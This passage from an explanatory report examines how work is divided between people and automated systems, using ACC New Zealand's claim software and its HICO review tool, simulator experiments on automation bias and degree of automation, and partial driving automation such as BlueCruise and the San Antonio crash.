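Recent figures are less detailed. ACC (2025) reported that it accepts about 97% of some two million claims a year, most of them automatically, and that the software still can't decline a claim. ACC's undated page *How we use algorithms to improve customer experience* reports that 92% of general claims are approved automatically.

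### Seven errors in 37,000 claims

ACC staff check about 650 automatically accepted claims each week. Any claim that looks doubtful to a checker goes to a second team, and if that team declines it, ACC counts it as a wrong acceptance. By October 2019, staff had checked 37,000 claims and found seven wrong acceptances, about one in 5,300.

The software handled 1.18 million claims in its first year. At the same rate, it would have wrongly accepted about 220 of them. This estimate is based on only seven cases, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 90 to 460. Even 460 is far below the limit that ACC's consultants had recommended. They advised rebuilding the models if checks found more than 30 errors in 20,000 claims, which would be about 1,770 in a year of that size.

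The interval holds only if the checkers catch every error, which is unlikely. At 650 claims a week, the whole team would come across one wrong acceptance about every eight weeks. Checking for errors this rare is itself a vigilance task, and people tend to miss rare targets. The estimate for the year would rise to about 450 if the checkers caught half of the errors, and to about 1,100 if they caught one in five.

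Tests before the launch suggest that the true figure could be around this level or higher. At the 90% setting, ACC had eventually declined 409 of the 115,558 diagnoses that the model accepted. If 119 in every 329 of those were real errors, as in the expert's sample, the model wrongly accepted about 150 diagnoses, or one in 780. That is nearly seven times the rate the checkers found, and would mean about 1,500 wrong acceptances a year. The comparison is rough, because the test counted diagnoses instead of claims and ACC improved the model afterwards. The expert also had more reason to be suspicious than the weekly checkers, since ACC had declined every claim in the sample.

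ACC could test its checkers with catch trials. It could slip a few claims that staff had rightly declined into each month's checks and count how many the checkers sent on to the second team.

The checks are useful even if they miss errors, because they show what kind of errors the software makes. Most of the wrong acceptances had the same cause: the accident on the form couldn't have produced the injury. The model checks for warning words but can't tell whether the story makes sense. In the early tests, for example, some people had been hurt by a bodily function instead of an outside force, so ACC added "yawn" to the model's list of words. An officer with 30 seconds to read the form might have noticed such problems.

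ACC's review compared the software's errors with the consultants' limit, but not with the errors of the staff who used to do the job. The earlier tests couldn't make that comparison either, because they used ACC's past decisions as the right answers. The figures therefore don't prove that the software was better than a human. The case for leaving it unwatched rests mostly on the accept-only rule and the low cost of a typical error, which might make even 1,500 wrong acceptances a year tolerable. The same error rate would be much harder to defend if each error left an injured person without cover.

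In December 2020, ACC reported that errors were still far below the consultants' limit. No later audit of the software's accuracy seems to be public.

### The accident-description models

The same system also sorts doctors' accident descriptions into categories, such as the cause of the injury and the sport involved, but this went less well. Doctors write the descriptions in their own words. ACC uses the categories to plan injury prevention and set levies, and Statistics New Zealand and the workplace safety regulator use them too. Staff chose the categories by hand until 2018, when ACC gave the work to a separate set of models, one for each possible category. Each model looks for words that suggest its category, such as "ruck" and "maul" for rugby.

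After the launch, the number of injuries recorded in some categories changed suddenly, although people weren't having different accidents. This distorted ACC's calculation of how much its injury-prevention programmes were worth. The numbers changed partly because ACC had redefined some categories, and partly because the models had learned from data in which staff had never used the old categories consistently. ACC had also set a low threshold for accepting a model's answer, and many claims ended up in default categories.

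The software shortened words to their roots and confused "bit" with "bite", so some models could attribute an injury from a bit of wood to an animal. From March 2019, ACC's analysts changed 31 of the 229 models, and the new versions went into use that July. ACC also stopped using the models to identify the sport if the doctor had already entered it on the form. It found the doctor's entry more accurate because the information came from people with first-hand knowledge of the accident.

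These models had no equivalent of the accept-only rule, which limits errors to those that favour the claimant, because no kind of wrong category is reliably harmless. Their errors also tended to be consistent. If one officer confuses two sports and another doesn't, the effect on national statistics is small, but a model that confuses them does so in every claim it codes. ACC had recognised this risk in its privacy assessment before the launch, and expected systematic errors to be easier to correct than the varied habits of its staff.

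ACC noticed the problem because its totals looked wrong. The usual performance figure didn't show it. The models filled in all the main categories for about 95% of claims, but this measures how often they give an answer, not how often the answer is right. Watching totals is a reasonable substitute for checking individual cases, as long as someone knows roughly what the totals should be.

In 2018, ACC said that these categories would not be used in cover decisions. But according to its April 2022 model documentation, the models' predictions inform cover decisions when the form leaves details out. If so, an error that once affected only statistics could now affect whether the software holds a claim.

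### AI that flags claimants for review

The accept-only rule applies to the decision to cover an injury. ACC must then decide how much help to give and when to stop paying. Its 2022 documentation describes models that predict whether a claimant will need income payments or rehabilitation. If the predicted need was low, the claimant got no case manager until they or their doctor asked for help. This was part of a wider move away from individual case managers. Michael Frampton, a deputy chief executive of ACC, later said that move "did not work" (Walton, 2026, *ACC defends AI assessment tool amid surge in claim suspensions*). ACC has since hired hundreds more case managers.

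ACC now also uses AI when it considers stopping payments, where a mistake can hurt claimants most. In November 2025, Frampton confirmed to RNZ (2025) that it was using AI to "help identify cases where the client may benefit from a further review". He presented this as a way to make sure people were getting the right support. But ACC's minister had also ordered it to reduce the number of long-term claimants, which had reached a record of about 25,000. The Otago Daily Times' *ACC using AI to help decide who goes back to work* gave ACC's target as 11,675 departures by June 2026. Warren Forster, a lawyer who represents claimants, objected that nothing in ACC's proposals dealt with rehabilitation.

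A year later, RNZ obtained internal documents about the tool, called HICO. Bradley (2026) reported in *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants for staff to consider* that ACC began a trial of it in October 2025 and had it fully in use by June 2026. HICO runs on Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 3.5. It reads medical notes, scans, letters and transcripts of phone calls with people who have been receiving income payments for sprains and other minor injuries. The stated goal was to find claims that clinical advisers could suspend quickly. During the trial, HICO labelled each claim "suspend", "client on track" or "cannot assess". Claims labelled "suspend" went to a case manager, who could refer them to a clinical adviser.

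ACC says that the tool makes no decisions or recommendations and only points staff to claims that need a review. A person does make the decision, as with held claims under the 2018 system. But an officer with a held claim doesn't know its score, whereas a case manager in the trial received claims that the tool had already labelled "suspend". ACC also told staff to ask the adviser "why you think incapacity is not related to the covered injury", although the standard question to the adviser was more neutral. This is supplementary use, which carries a risk of automation bias. ACC itself listed staff relying too much on the tool as a risk.

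The first version of HICO flagged about 80% of the claims it examined, and staff found false positives among them. ACC adjusted it until it flagged about half. In the trial, clinical advisers recommended suspension for 23.5% of the claims that came through HICO, compared with about 15% of the claims that staff had picked themselves.

This could mean that HICO is better at finding people who no longer qualify, that staff were more willing to suspend someone a computer had already marked for suspension, or both. The two percentages aren't enough to tell which. ACC could test this by putting some claims the tool had labelled "client on track" into the same queue, without telling staff which were which. If staff suspended those people more often than they did under ordinary reviews, the queue itself would be influencing them.

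Staff don't follow the tool every time. Frampton told RNZ that they had reviewed about 2,100 flagged claims and changed nothing in half of them. In the other half, they increased, modified or suspended the claimant's support, but he couldn't say how often they did each. Walton also reported that the number of suspension letters rose from 26,305 in 2024 to 54,139 in 2025 and 68,147 in the first ten months of 2026. Forster accused ACC of using HICO to cut costs aggressively, but the tool can't directly account for more than a small part of the rise. Even if every change to a flagged claim had been a suspension, that would be about 1,050 people. Most of the increase in 2025 also probably came before the trial began. Frampton said the number rose because ACC had started sending the letter in more situations, such as when a medical certificate expires.

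The main protection for people whom ACC suspends is an independent review. An advocate quoted in Libatique's *ACC faces scrutiny over long-term exits and AI use* estimated that a review takes at least six to eight months. Jacob Hamlin, a former software engineer with a concussion, won his review after ACC stopped his payments, but two months later he was still waiting for the money and his family had spent its savings. Nothing suggests that AI flagged his claim, but his case shows that a wrong suspension can harm a claimant much more than the day's delay caused by wrongly holding a claim.

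## Simulator experiments on which steps to automate

ACC's records can't show how its officers would have worked if the software had taken over a different part of each claim. In a simulator, researchers can make this kind of comparison by giving people the same job with more or fewer steps automated, and they can make the automation fail without hurting anyone.

### Leaving the last step to the pilot

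In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, Hancock (2013) had 12 professional pilots do three tasks at once in a single-seat flight simulator. They kept the aircraft on a path ahead of them (tracking), pressed a key when one of five lights or four gauges left its normal state (monitoring), and destroyed targets on the ground (targeting). The pilots always did the tracking and monitoring by hand, and Hancock varied only how much of the targeting they did.

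In the manual condition, a pilot had to find each target, identify its shape, choose the matching weapon and fire. With partial automation, the computer found and identified the target and selected the weapon, but the pilot decided whether to release it. With full automation, the computer also fired the weapon, which was the only difference between the two automated conditions. Every pilot flew three four-minute manual trials and one six-minute trial with each kind of automation.

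Hancock reported t statistics but no effect sizes. When the same people take part in both conditions, the standardised effect size is

d = t / √n,

where n is the number of people. This is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the individual differences. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Comparison | Better condition | Effect size |
|---|---|---:|
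| Tracking, manual or partial automation | Partial | 1.03 |
| Tracking, manual or full automation | Full | 2.08 |
| Tracking, partial or full automation | Full | 0.65 |
| Monitoring speed, partial or full automation | Partial | 0.66 |

The pilots tracked better the more of the targeting the computer did. (Hancock's article gives a higher average error for automated trials, 1.37, than for manual ones, 1.19. These numbers are probably a misprint, since the article's text and graph both show manual tracking as the worst.) But the pilots took longer to respond to the lights and gauges when the computer fired (3.81 seconds) than when they did the firing themselves (3.28 seconds). Neither response time differed significantly from that in manual flight.

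Hancock attributes the difference to where the pilots looked. When the computer could fire on its own, they felt they had to keep watching the middle of the screen, where the targets appeared. The flight path was there too, which may be why they tracked it so well, but the lights and gauges were off to one side. When nothing could happen without their consent, they felt free to look away. He didn't test this directly, but it fits both results. It would also mean that automating the last step gave the pilots something extra to supervise.

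Twelve pilots are enough to show that automating the targeting improved tracking, because the effect was large and each pilot served as his or her own comparison. The differences between partial and full automation are much less certain. The 95% confidence interval for the half-second difference in monitoring runs from about 0.02 seconds to just over one second. Both differences have p-values of about 0.045, so neither would be significant after the standard correction for two comparisons. A study of 12 people has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect size is about 0.9 or more. Hancock found no differences in how hard the pilots felt they were working, but he could easily have missed a moderate one.

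The experiment also can't show much about complacency. In each automated trial, the computer picked the wrong weapon for the last target, and the pilots caught this every time but one. But they had been flying with the automation for only six minutes and, unlike pilots on a routine patrol, they knew that Hancock would ask them how many targets the fully automated system had correctly destroyed.

Hancock concluded that pilots should keep control of weapon release. His results don't really settle this, because full automation was better for tracking and partial automation was better for monitoring, and he acknowledged that the two are hard to weigh against each other. A better reason to leave the decision with the pilot is that people will hold the pilot responsible for it.

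### Three aids for the same faults

Hancock's two conditions differed in their degree of automation, which is how much of a task the machine does and how far it goes from gathering information to acting. The term combines two older ideas that *What to Automate* (2013) separates. The type of automation is the kind of mental work it supports, and the level is how person and machine divide control. The degree rises if the machine does more of one step or also takes on a later one.

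*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) compared three degrees of automation in a longer experiment with 56 engineering students. The students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, which ran by itself until a fault occurred, such as a leaking valve. The student then had to find the cause, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand during the one-minute repair. The students also had two small side tasks, one of which was to record the carbon dioxide level every minute.

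One group of 14 worked without an aid. The second group had an aid that gave a diagnosis, and the third group's aid also listed the actions to take. The fourth group's aid did both and then carried out the actions once the student confirmed them. The students worked for five 40-minute blocks, with the aids available only in the middle three. In those blocks, the aids diagnosed 18 faults correctly and one incorrectly.

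The aids were useful when they were right. Students with an aid ordered the correct repair almost every time, compared with about 91% of the time for students without one. The most automated aid also helped students most in keeping the oxygen level within its limits.

Students with the most automated aid took about 21 seconds to identify a fault, while the other two aided groups took 28. All three aids gave the same diagnoses, so the students with the most automated aid seem to have accepted them sooner. When a diagnosis was especially hard to verify, they also skipped more of the necessary checks than the other groups did.

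In the last block, everyone went back to working by hand, which tested what researchers call return-to-manual performance. All the aided groups identified faults faster than in the first block, presumably because of practice. The groups whose aids had only diagnosed faults or recommended actions had also become much better at keeping the oxygen level steady during a repair, while the group whose aid had carried out the actions had become slightly worse at this.

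Manzey and colleagues called this evidence weak, and the difference was statistically significant only when they combined the other two groups. The result makes sense, though, because these students had spent two hours checking diagnoses without stabilising the system themselves. They stayed good at diagnosis but stopped improving at stabilising the system.

When the aid made its one wrong diagnosis, 6 of the 14 students whose aid only diagnosed faults accepted it. So did 7 of the 14 whose aid also recommended actions and 5 of the 14 whose aid carried them out. Without an aid, only one student in 14 misdiagnosed the same fault. Manzey and colleagues had warned the students that the aids weren't perfect and told them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

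Groups of 14 are too small to show that the three aids were equally risky. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the second and third aids runs from about 22 percentage points in one direction to 51 in the other. In two earlier experiments that Manzey and colleagues discussed, wrong advice did more harm when the aid recommended what to do. One tested pilots whose aircraft were icing up. When the aid was wrong, they did worse if it recommended a response than if it only indicated where the ice was.

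Even so, automation bias clearly appeared with the aid that did least, which counts against the claim that automating less protects the operator. Students with that aid still had to plan the response and carry it out themselves, yet nearly half of them accepted a wrong diagnosis. All three aids automated the diagnosis, and whatever the students did afterwards depended on it. Leaving people more of the later steps may keep them in practice at those steps, but it gives them no particular reason to question the diagnosis.

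This supports the 2019 proposal's claim that even a small automated part has to be very reliable. It also shows a difficulty with complementary allocation when one part depends on the result of another. A student who starts from the wrong diagnosis will probably carry out the wrong repair, however skilfully, whereas the officer in the border example can search a bag properly even if the gate has misread the passport.

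### Looking without seeing

Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened all the readings they needed to see that it was wrong. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. Students who caught the error slowed down, apparently because they noticed that something didn't fit.

Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 students, all using the most automated aid. This time they stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the aid's final diagnosis, which was wrong, and asked what the readings had shown. Of the eleven students who accepted it, six hadn't opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them couldn't correctly report what they had seen, and three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it was much too low. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid but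 followed it anyway.

An organisation that checks whether staff open the right screens would therefore miss some who are complacent. Catch trials avoid this problem because they test whether people notice an error.

The second experiment also tested whether people check more carefully after seeing an aid fail. For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong as well. Of these 44 students, 2 accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail. The number of correct diagnoses in between, either 5 or 20, made no clear difference.

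This is more encouraging than the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which a single correct task seemed to be enough for vigilance to wear off. The students' trust in the aid slowly recovered after the early failure, but they went on checking nearly all the necessary readings for two hours. They may have found this easier than the programmers did because their training had taught them exactly which readings to open. Two hours is short compared with the months over which operators get used to a machine, a limitation that Manzey and colleagues pointed out.

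### Where the costs rise

In 2014, Manzey and Onnasch published a meta-analysis with Christopher Wickens and another researcher. They combined 18 experiments, including the first with the life-support system, to see how performance changes as the degree of automation rises. They divided automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, for example, a machine might flag abnormal symptoms, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or run the pump that delivers it.

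Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated a correlation called Kendall's tau. In its simplest form, this is

τ = (C − D) / (C + D),

where C is the number of pairs in which the more automated condition scored higher and D is the number in which it scored lower. A value of 1 means that scores always rose with the degree of automation, and −1 means that they always fell.

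| Measure | Experiments | Average τ |
|---|---:|---:|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| How hard people feel they are working | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Situation awareness means knowing what the system is doing and what it is likely to do next. The researchers counted following wrong advice as a sign that people had lost this awareness. Overall, the more a machine did, the more it helped when it worked and the worse people coped when it stopped. The researchers called this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The result for how hard people felt they were working just missed statistical significance.

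The researchers then looked at the six experiments in which the machine only analysed information in some conditions and also chose an action in others. In these, the correlation with routine performance rose to 0.68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. They concluded that people are much more vulnerable to failures when a machine chooses actions for them. Deciding what to do seems to keep people more aware of what is going on than reading someone else's decision does.

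This advice is useful for deciding where to divide a task, but the evidence for it is weaker than a correlation of −0.90 suggests. Only two of the six experiments measured return-to-manual performance, and Manzey's group ran both. In the one with the life-support system, the decline came a stage later. Students whose aid recommended actions did fine when they returned to manual work, and only those whose aid carried out the actions had trouble. The correlation also shows which condition did better but not by how much, so the effect that Manzey and colleagues had called weak counted as a strong one.

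There is better evidence for the general trade-off than for the exact point at which the drawbacks increase. The researchers also warned against the common advice to choose a medium degree of automation, since they found no degree below which the benefits came without drawbacks.

### The challenge from realistic control rooms

Most of the 18 experiments used students, and most of the tasks were far simpler than running a power station. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) therefore tested the lumberjack effect with expert operators in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear control room. Crews used a computerised procedure system to run tests on the plant's pressure-relief system, either manually or with one of three degrees of automation.

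During the tests, a valve failed to close. The crews handled the failure about equally well whatever the degree of automation, and their situation awareness, on the researchers' own measure, was better with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in the same issue of the journal with *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Their main objection was that the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation breaks down or gives bad advice, but in this experiment the procedure system worked properly and a valve in the plant failed. Automation that helps crews manage faults might well improve their response to a broken valve. The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could test only half of the trade-off.

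Wickens and colleagues also doubted the measure of situation awareness. It tested whether operators knew which readings were important at a given moment, but an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. With eight crews in each condition, the study may also have been too small to find a difference. Operators reported feeling more out of the loop as the degree of automation rose, as the lumberjack effect predicts.

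The objection about the valve is strong, but Jamieson and Skraaning's result is still useful because operators in real plants have to deal with broken valves as well as broken computers. In that study at least, leaving more of the procedure to the machine didn't noticeably stop experts from dealing with a fault elsewhere in the plant. The study provides little evidence about whether they would have noticed a mistake in the procedure system itself, which is what matters most for the control problem.

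Another realistic study was favourable to automation. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, compared levels of automation in rail signalling. People felt less busy as the level rose, even during disruptions to the service, and at the highest level performance varied least from person to person. Balfe et al. added that a middle level could give much of the benefit, possibly with lower cost and less complexity.

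More generally, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use experimental data to predict how people will perform with a reasonably complex system, because such systems differ from simple ones in kind and not just in size. They would prefer researchers to draw principles from close study of real work. If they are right, a border agency can't learn from a simulated space capsule how its officers will react to a new gate. But Wickens and colleagues accept that the evidence from complex workplaces is still unclear, so on either view the agency would be wise to test the gate with its own officers. The two sides have since moved on to arguing about what should count as an automation failure.

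### Handing a task back for ten minutes

In all of these experiments, the researchers fixed the division of labour for each block or trial in advance. *What to Automate* attributes many of automation's unexpected drawbacks to designers doing the same in real systems. The alternative is adaptive allocation, which moves tasks between person and machine during the work and is one way to apply the 2019 proposal's principle of dynamism.

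In 1996, Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy had participants in a flight simulation do tracking and fuel management by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. The automation occasionally failed, and participants were supposed to notice. They worked for three 30-minute sessions, and every group was poor at detecting the failures for the first 40 minutes.

In the middle of the second session, the researchers had one group do the engine task by hand for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been monitoring badly did this. The automation then took over again, and both groups detected significantly more failures than comparison groups whose engine task had stayed automated throughout.

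Ten minutes of manual work may have reminded people what the gauges looked like when something was wrong, or it may have broken the monotony. It's hard to know which, because the comparison groups had no interruption. The experiment also ended about 40 minutes later, so it can't show how often an organisation would have to repeat the manual work.

Handing cases back also has a drawback, because people make mistakes during the ten minutes. Suppose a machine gets 1% of cases wrong, its supervisor normally catches 30% of those errors, and a person working by hand gets 3% of cases wrong. Of every 9,000 cases, the organisation hands 1,000 back. The person makes 30 errors in those, whereas the machine and its supervisor would have left seven, so the handover adds 23 errors. In the other 8,000 cases the machine makes 80 errors, of which the supervisor would normally catch 24. To offset the 23 added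 errors, she has to catch 47 of the 80, or about 59%.

That improvement is large but perhaps not impossible. If the machine gets only 0.1% of cases wrong, though, it makes eight errors in the 8,000 cases, and catching all of them wouldn't make up for the roughly 29 extra errors in the cases done by hand. Handing back work to keep people watchful therefore makes sense only for machines that still fail fairly often, unless the errors people catch are much more harmful than the ones they make. With a very reliable machine, the better reason to hand work back is to keep people able to do it if the machine breaks down. Hancock also warned that people need time to pick up a task and to let go of it whenever control changes.

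In *Adaptive Automation*, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) reviewed later research for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on systems that change the degree of automation in real time, for example when an operator's performance drops or workload rises. They found that these systems generally improved performance and helped operators understand the automation. They also seemed to help operators notice and recover from failures, although there was less research on that.

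One of the better experiments measured students' brain activity during a tracking task and gave them automated help when their workload rose. A comparison group received help on the same schedule, regardless of their own workload. The first group tracked better and felt less busy, which suggests that the timing of the help mattered. In another experiment, students supervised several unmanned vehicles and had to notice when a target moved on a map. They did best when automation came on only after their performance had dropped, less well when it was always on, and worst without it.

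Several other studies had no comparison like this. In one, people controlling four drones performed 50% better with adaptive help than with no help, but the study didn't test automation that stayed on all the time, which might have done just as well. O'Hara and Higgins found the same weakness in a study of collision avoidance in cars. In a study of lane-keeping, the adaptive system gave drivers alerts while the fixed one gave them only a display, so the alerts alone could explain the difference.

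Changing the division of labour can also distract people. In one of the reviewed experiments, switching made performance worse when people were already very busy. In another, operators performed better and felt more confident when they, rather than the system, decided when to switch, but they also had more work to do, presumably because making that decision is another task.

Which stage of the task is automated may matter here too. In a simulation of air traffic control, adaptive automation worked better for gathering information and carrying out actions than for analysing information and making decisions. So an adaptive system might work best if it leaves analysis and decisions to the controller, although automating actions may also leave her out of practice at carrying them out.

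In the 1996 experiment, Parasuraman and his colleagues gave people more to do so that they would watch the machine more carefully. Most of these adaptive systems instead take tasks away when people are busy, which can greatly reduce overload. But complacency occurs when other tasks compete for people's attention, so the machine will tend to take over just when its operator is least likely to check it.

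## Cars that steer while the driver watches

Carmakers also have to decide which steps to automate, and their customers use the resulting systems on public roads. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels. At Level 1, the car controls either speed or steering, and the driver controls the other. Adaptive cruise control, for example, holds a chosen speed and slows the car behind slower traffic while the driver steers. At Level 2, also called partial automation, the car controls both. The driver supervises, which means watching for hazards and taking over if the automation makes a mistake.

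Level 1 splits the driving by step and leaves the driver to steer all the time, which she can't do without looking at the road. At Level 2, she can look at her phone for several seconds and usually nothing will happen. Her job is then much like that of Bainbridge's plant operator, and she faces the same limit on how long anyone can keep watching when little happens.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, studied drivers of a Volvo S90. It reported in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* that they became disengaged when they used Pilot Assist, Volvo's Level 2 system. With adaptive cruise control alone, they were less likely to become disengaged than when they drove manually. The study was observational, so differences in the roads and traffic where people use each system may explain part of the result.

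Steering may help a driver catch the cruise control's errors, even though there is evidence that other tasks draw people's attention away from a machine. An operator who is planning tomorrow's production doesn't need to look at today's gauges, but a driver needs the same view of the road to steer as to supervise the cruise control. She'll probably see a stopped car even if she isn't thinking about the cruise control. If this explanation is right, other work can help people catch a machine's errors, as long as it makes them look where the errors would show.

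### The San Antonio crash

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling at about 75 mph in the centre lane of a highway in San Antonio, Texas. Its driver was using BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, in a mode that allows hands-free driving on certain highways. A Honda had stopped in the same lane. A car ahead of the Ford changed lanes in time, but neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered, and the collision killed the Honda's driver.

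Two years later, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published its findings in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). The report gives the probable cause as the Ford driver's failure to respond because he was distracted, which it attributes to his relying too much on the automation and disengaging from driving. He had been following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. In the last five seconds, while the car covered about 167 metres, he looked at the road three times for a total of no more than 0.4 seconds. He later told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road".

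A camera on the steering column was tracking the San Antonio driver's gaze, and the car had alerted him to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the impact. But BlueCruise classified a driver as distracted only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and a glance of 0.2 seconds at the road restarted the count. A driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.9 seconds and glanced up for 0.2 could therefore have his eyes off the road 96% of the time without ever getting a warning. The San Antonio driver had looked away for at least 9.6 of the last 13 seconds, yet in the final five the system classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

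The car's cruise control hadn't malfunctioned either. Ford had designed it not to slow down at speeds above 65 mph for vehicles that its sensors had never detected moving, because it might mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car and brake suddenly in traffic. The owner's manual warned that the cruise control wasn't a collision avoidance system, but it didn't mention this gap. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, didn't detect the Honda. Ford told investigators that it wouldn't expect current systems to do so reliably at that speed in the dark.

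Spotting a stationary car was therefore the driver's job, but he may not have known how completely it depended on him. A driver who has watched the car slow smoothly behind hundreds of moving vehicles could reasonably expect it to slow for a stopped one. The 2019 proposal's division-of-labour principle is meant to prevent this kind of confusion.

The NTSB named the car's failure to detect the Honda as a contributing factor, along with the Honda's position in the lane. The Honda's driver had about four times the legal alcohol limit in Texas. People also look at screens when they drive manually, so one crash can't show how much BlueCruise added to the risk. The NTSB found overreliance in a second BlueCruise crash, which killed two people in Philadelphia eight days later, but the BlueCruise driver was also drunk, speeding and probably using her phone.

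### Letting the driver steer too

One way to keep Level 2 drivers active is to let them share the steering. When a driver moves to one side of her lane while passing a lorry, some lane-centring systems stay on. Researchers call this cooperative steering. Other systems switch off as soon as she turns the wheel. Cooperative steering is a kind of supplementary use, since the driver and the car both steer.

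There are good reasons to expect that letting drivers steer without switching the system off will help. Drivers tend to respond faster and make smaller corrections if their hands are already on the wheel, and they can feel adjustments that are too slight to see. A system that switches off whenever they steer may teach them to leave the wheel alone.

Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, tested this idea for IIHS with an online survey of 1,260 people who regularly used Level 2 systems. About half owned Fords or Nissans, whose systems stayed on when the driver steered. The rest owned Teslas or General Motors (GM) cars, whose systems at the time switched off when the driver steered. The owners watched three videos of a car like their own driving itself along a highway. In one, the road was empty, and in another, the car overtook a pickup truck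 whose trailer was close to the lane line. In the last, the pickup swerved in and out of its lane before the car overtook it. After each video, the owners said what they would do with their system on.

The table gives the average of the two makes in each group.

| What owners said they would do | System switches off | System stays on |
|---|---:|---:|
| Steer to one side, empty road | 13.5% | 22% |
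| Steer to one side, pickup close by | 30% | 38% |
| Steer to one side, pickup swerving | 33% | 42.5% |
| No hands on the wheel, empty road | 8% | 7.5% |
| No hands on the wheel, pickup close by | 9% | 5.5% |
| No hands on the wheel, pickup swerving | 10% | 5% |

Mueller and colleagues then adjusted the steering results for what owners said they would do without the system, and the hands-on-wheel results for how often owners usually drove hands-free. With the swerving pickup, owners of cooperative systems were 29% more likely to steer to one side (95% confidence interval 12% to 46%) and 48% less likely to have both hands off the wheel (22% to 67%). The 48% reduction is a difference of only about five people in 100, because most owners in both groups said they would have both hands on the wheel.

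The study is observational and measured what people said they would do, not what they did. Owners chose their own cars, so Ford and Nissan may attract people who like to steer. There is some sign of this on the empty road, where 28% of Ford and Nissan owners said they would steer to one side when driving manually, compared with 17.5% of the others. But in both scenarios with the pickup, the two groups gave almost the same answers about manual driving, which makes it more likely that the systems contributed to the difference.

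If the designs did influence drivers, they must have worked mainly through habit, because most owners in every group thought their lane centring stayed on when they steered. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying that small design differences "can nudge drivers toward safer habits". That is plausible, but a survey of intentions can't establish it. A carmaker could test it better by using a software update to give each design to a random half of its customers, then recording whether they keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road.

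The San Antonio crash also shows the limits of the idea, because BlueCruise is a cooperative system. Its hands-free mode would have stayed on if the driver had steered within his lane, but nothing required him to. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that most current systems merely allow the driver to steer. In each owner group, only 13% to 18% preferred to be involved in the steering, while about two-thirds or more preferred to let the system handle it. There is also very little steering to share on a long, straight highway.

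A system could require regular steering, which Mueller and colleagues think might suit people who never want to take part. But the steering would have to depend on what the driver sees. If a small tug on the wheel every 15 seconds is enough, the driver can do it while reading a message, much as Bainbridge's operators could write down readings without noticing them.

IIHS rates Level 2 systems with its *automation safeguards test and rating protocol V1*, which favours lane centring that encourages shared steering and calls for the driver to start or confirm every automated lane change. This is similar to leaving the pilots in Hancock's experiment to decide whether to fire. The driver makes the decision when she has reason to look around, although she could still confirm the lane change without checking her mirrors.

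### Whether partial automation prevents crashes

Level 2 systems could make driving safer even if drivers pay less attention. They keep a steady distance from the car in front and keep the car in its lane when the driver is tired. They improve safety overall only if they prevent more crashes than the added inattention causes.

Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, looked for this effect in police crash records from 17 US states between 2013 and 2022. Her results for the Nissan Rogue looked promising. On highways, Rogues with collision warning and automatic emergency braking hit the car in front 49% less often per mile than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features. The reduction was 54% for Rogues that also had adaptive cruise control and 62% for those with ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's Level 2 system.

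Cicchino then checked roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers have little use for ProPILOT Assist. The apparent benefit was just as large there, so something else about the cars or their drivers probably caused it. IIHS (2024) suggests better headlights as the cause, because Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good ones and the difference in crash rates was greatest in the dark. BMWs with partial automation didn't have significantly fewer lane-departure crashes than BMWs without it. Cicchino concluded that there was "no convincing evidence" that partial automation prevents crashes.

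Her study was observational, and she couldn't tell whether a system was on when a car crashed. The cars were from model years 2013 to 2019, and newer systems may be better. But an earlier study of GM cars with and without Super Cruise, GM's hands-free system, didn't report a meaningful difference in crash risk on highways either.

Inattention is only one possible reason that Level 2 systems show no visible benefit. Emergency braking already prevents many of the crashes that a Level 2 system might, and both rely on similar sensors. Drivers also use these systems on highways, where crashes are already less common. In 2021, US interstates accounted for 26% of the miles driven but only 10% of the crashes.

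More recent evidence for the emergency features is strong, though also observational. UMTRI (2026), the University of Michigan's transport research institute, worked with GM to match about 12 million cars from model years 2020 to 2024 with more than 700,000 crashes. It compared crashes that a feature could prevent with crashes that it couldn't, such as being hit from behind, which helps to allow for differences in how much people drive. For example, if cars without emergency braking hit the car in front 100 times for every 100 times they are hit from behind, and cars with it do so only 43 times, the estimated reduction is 57%, the figure UMTRI reported for rear-end crashes with injuries. Lane keep assist, which acts only when a car starts to leave its lane, reduced injury crashes in which a single car left the road by 14%.

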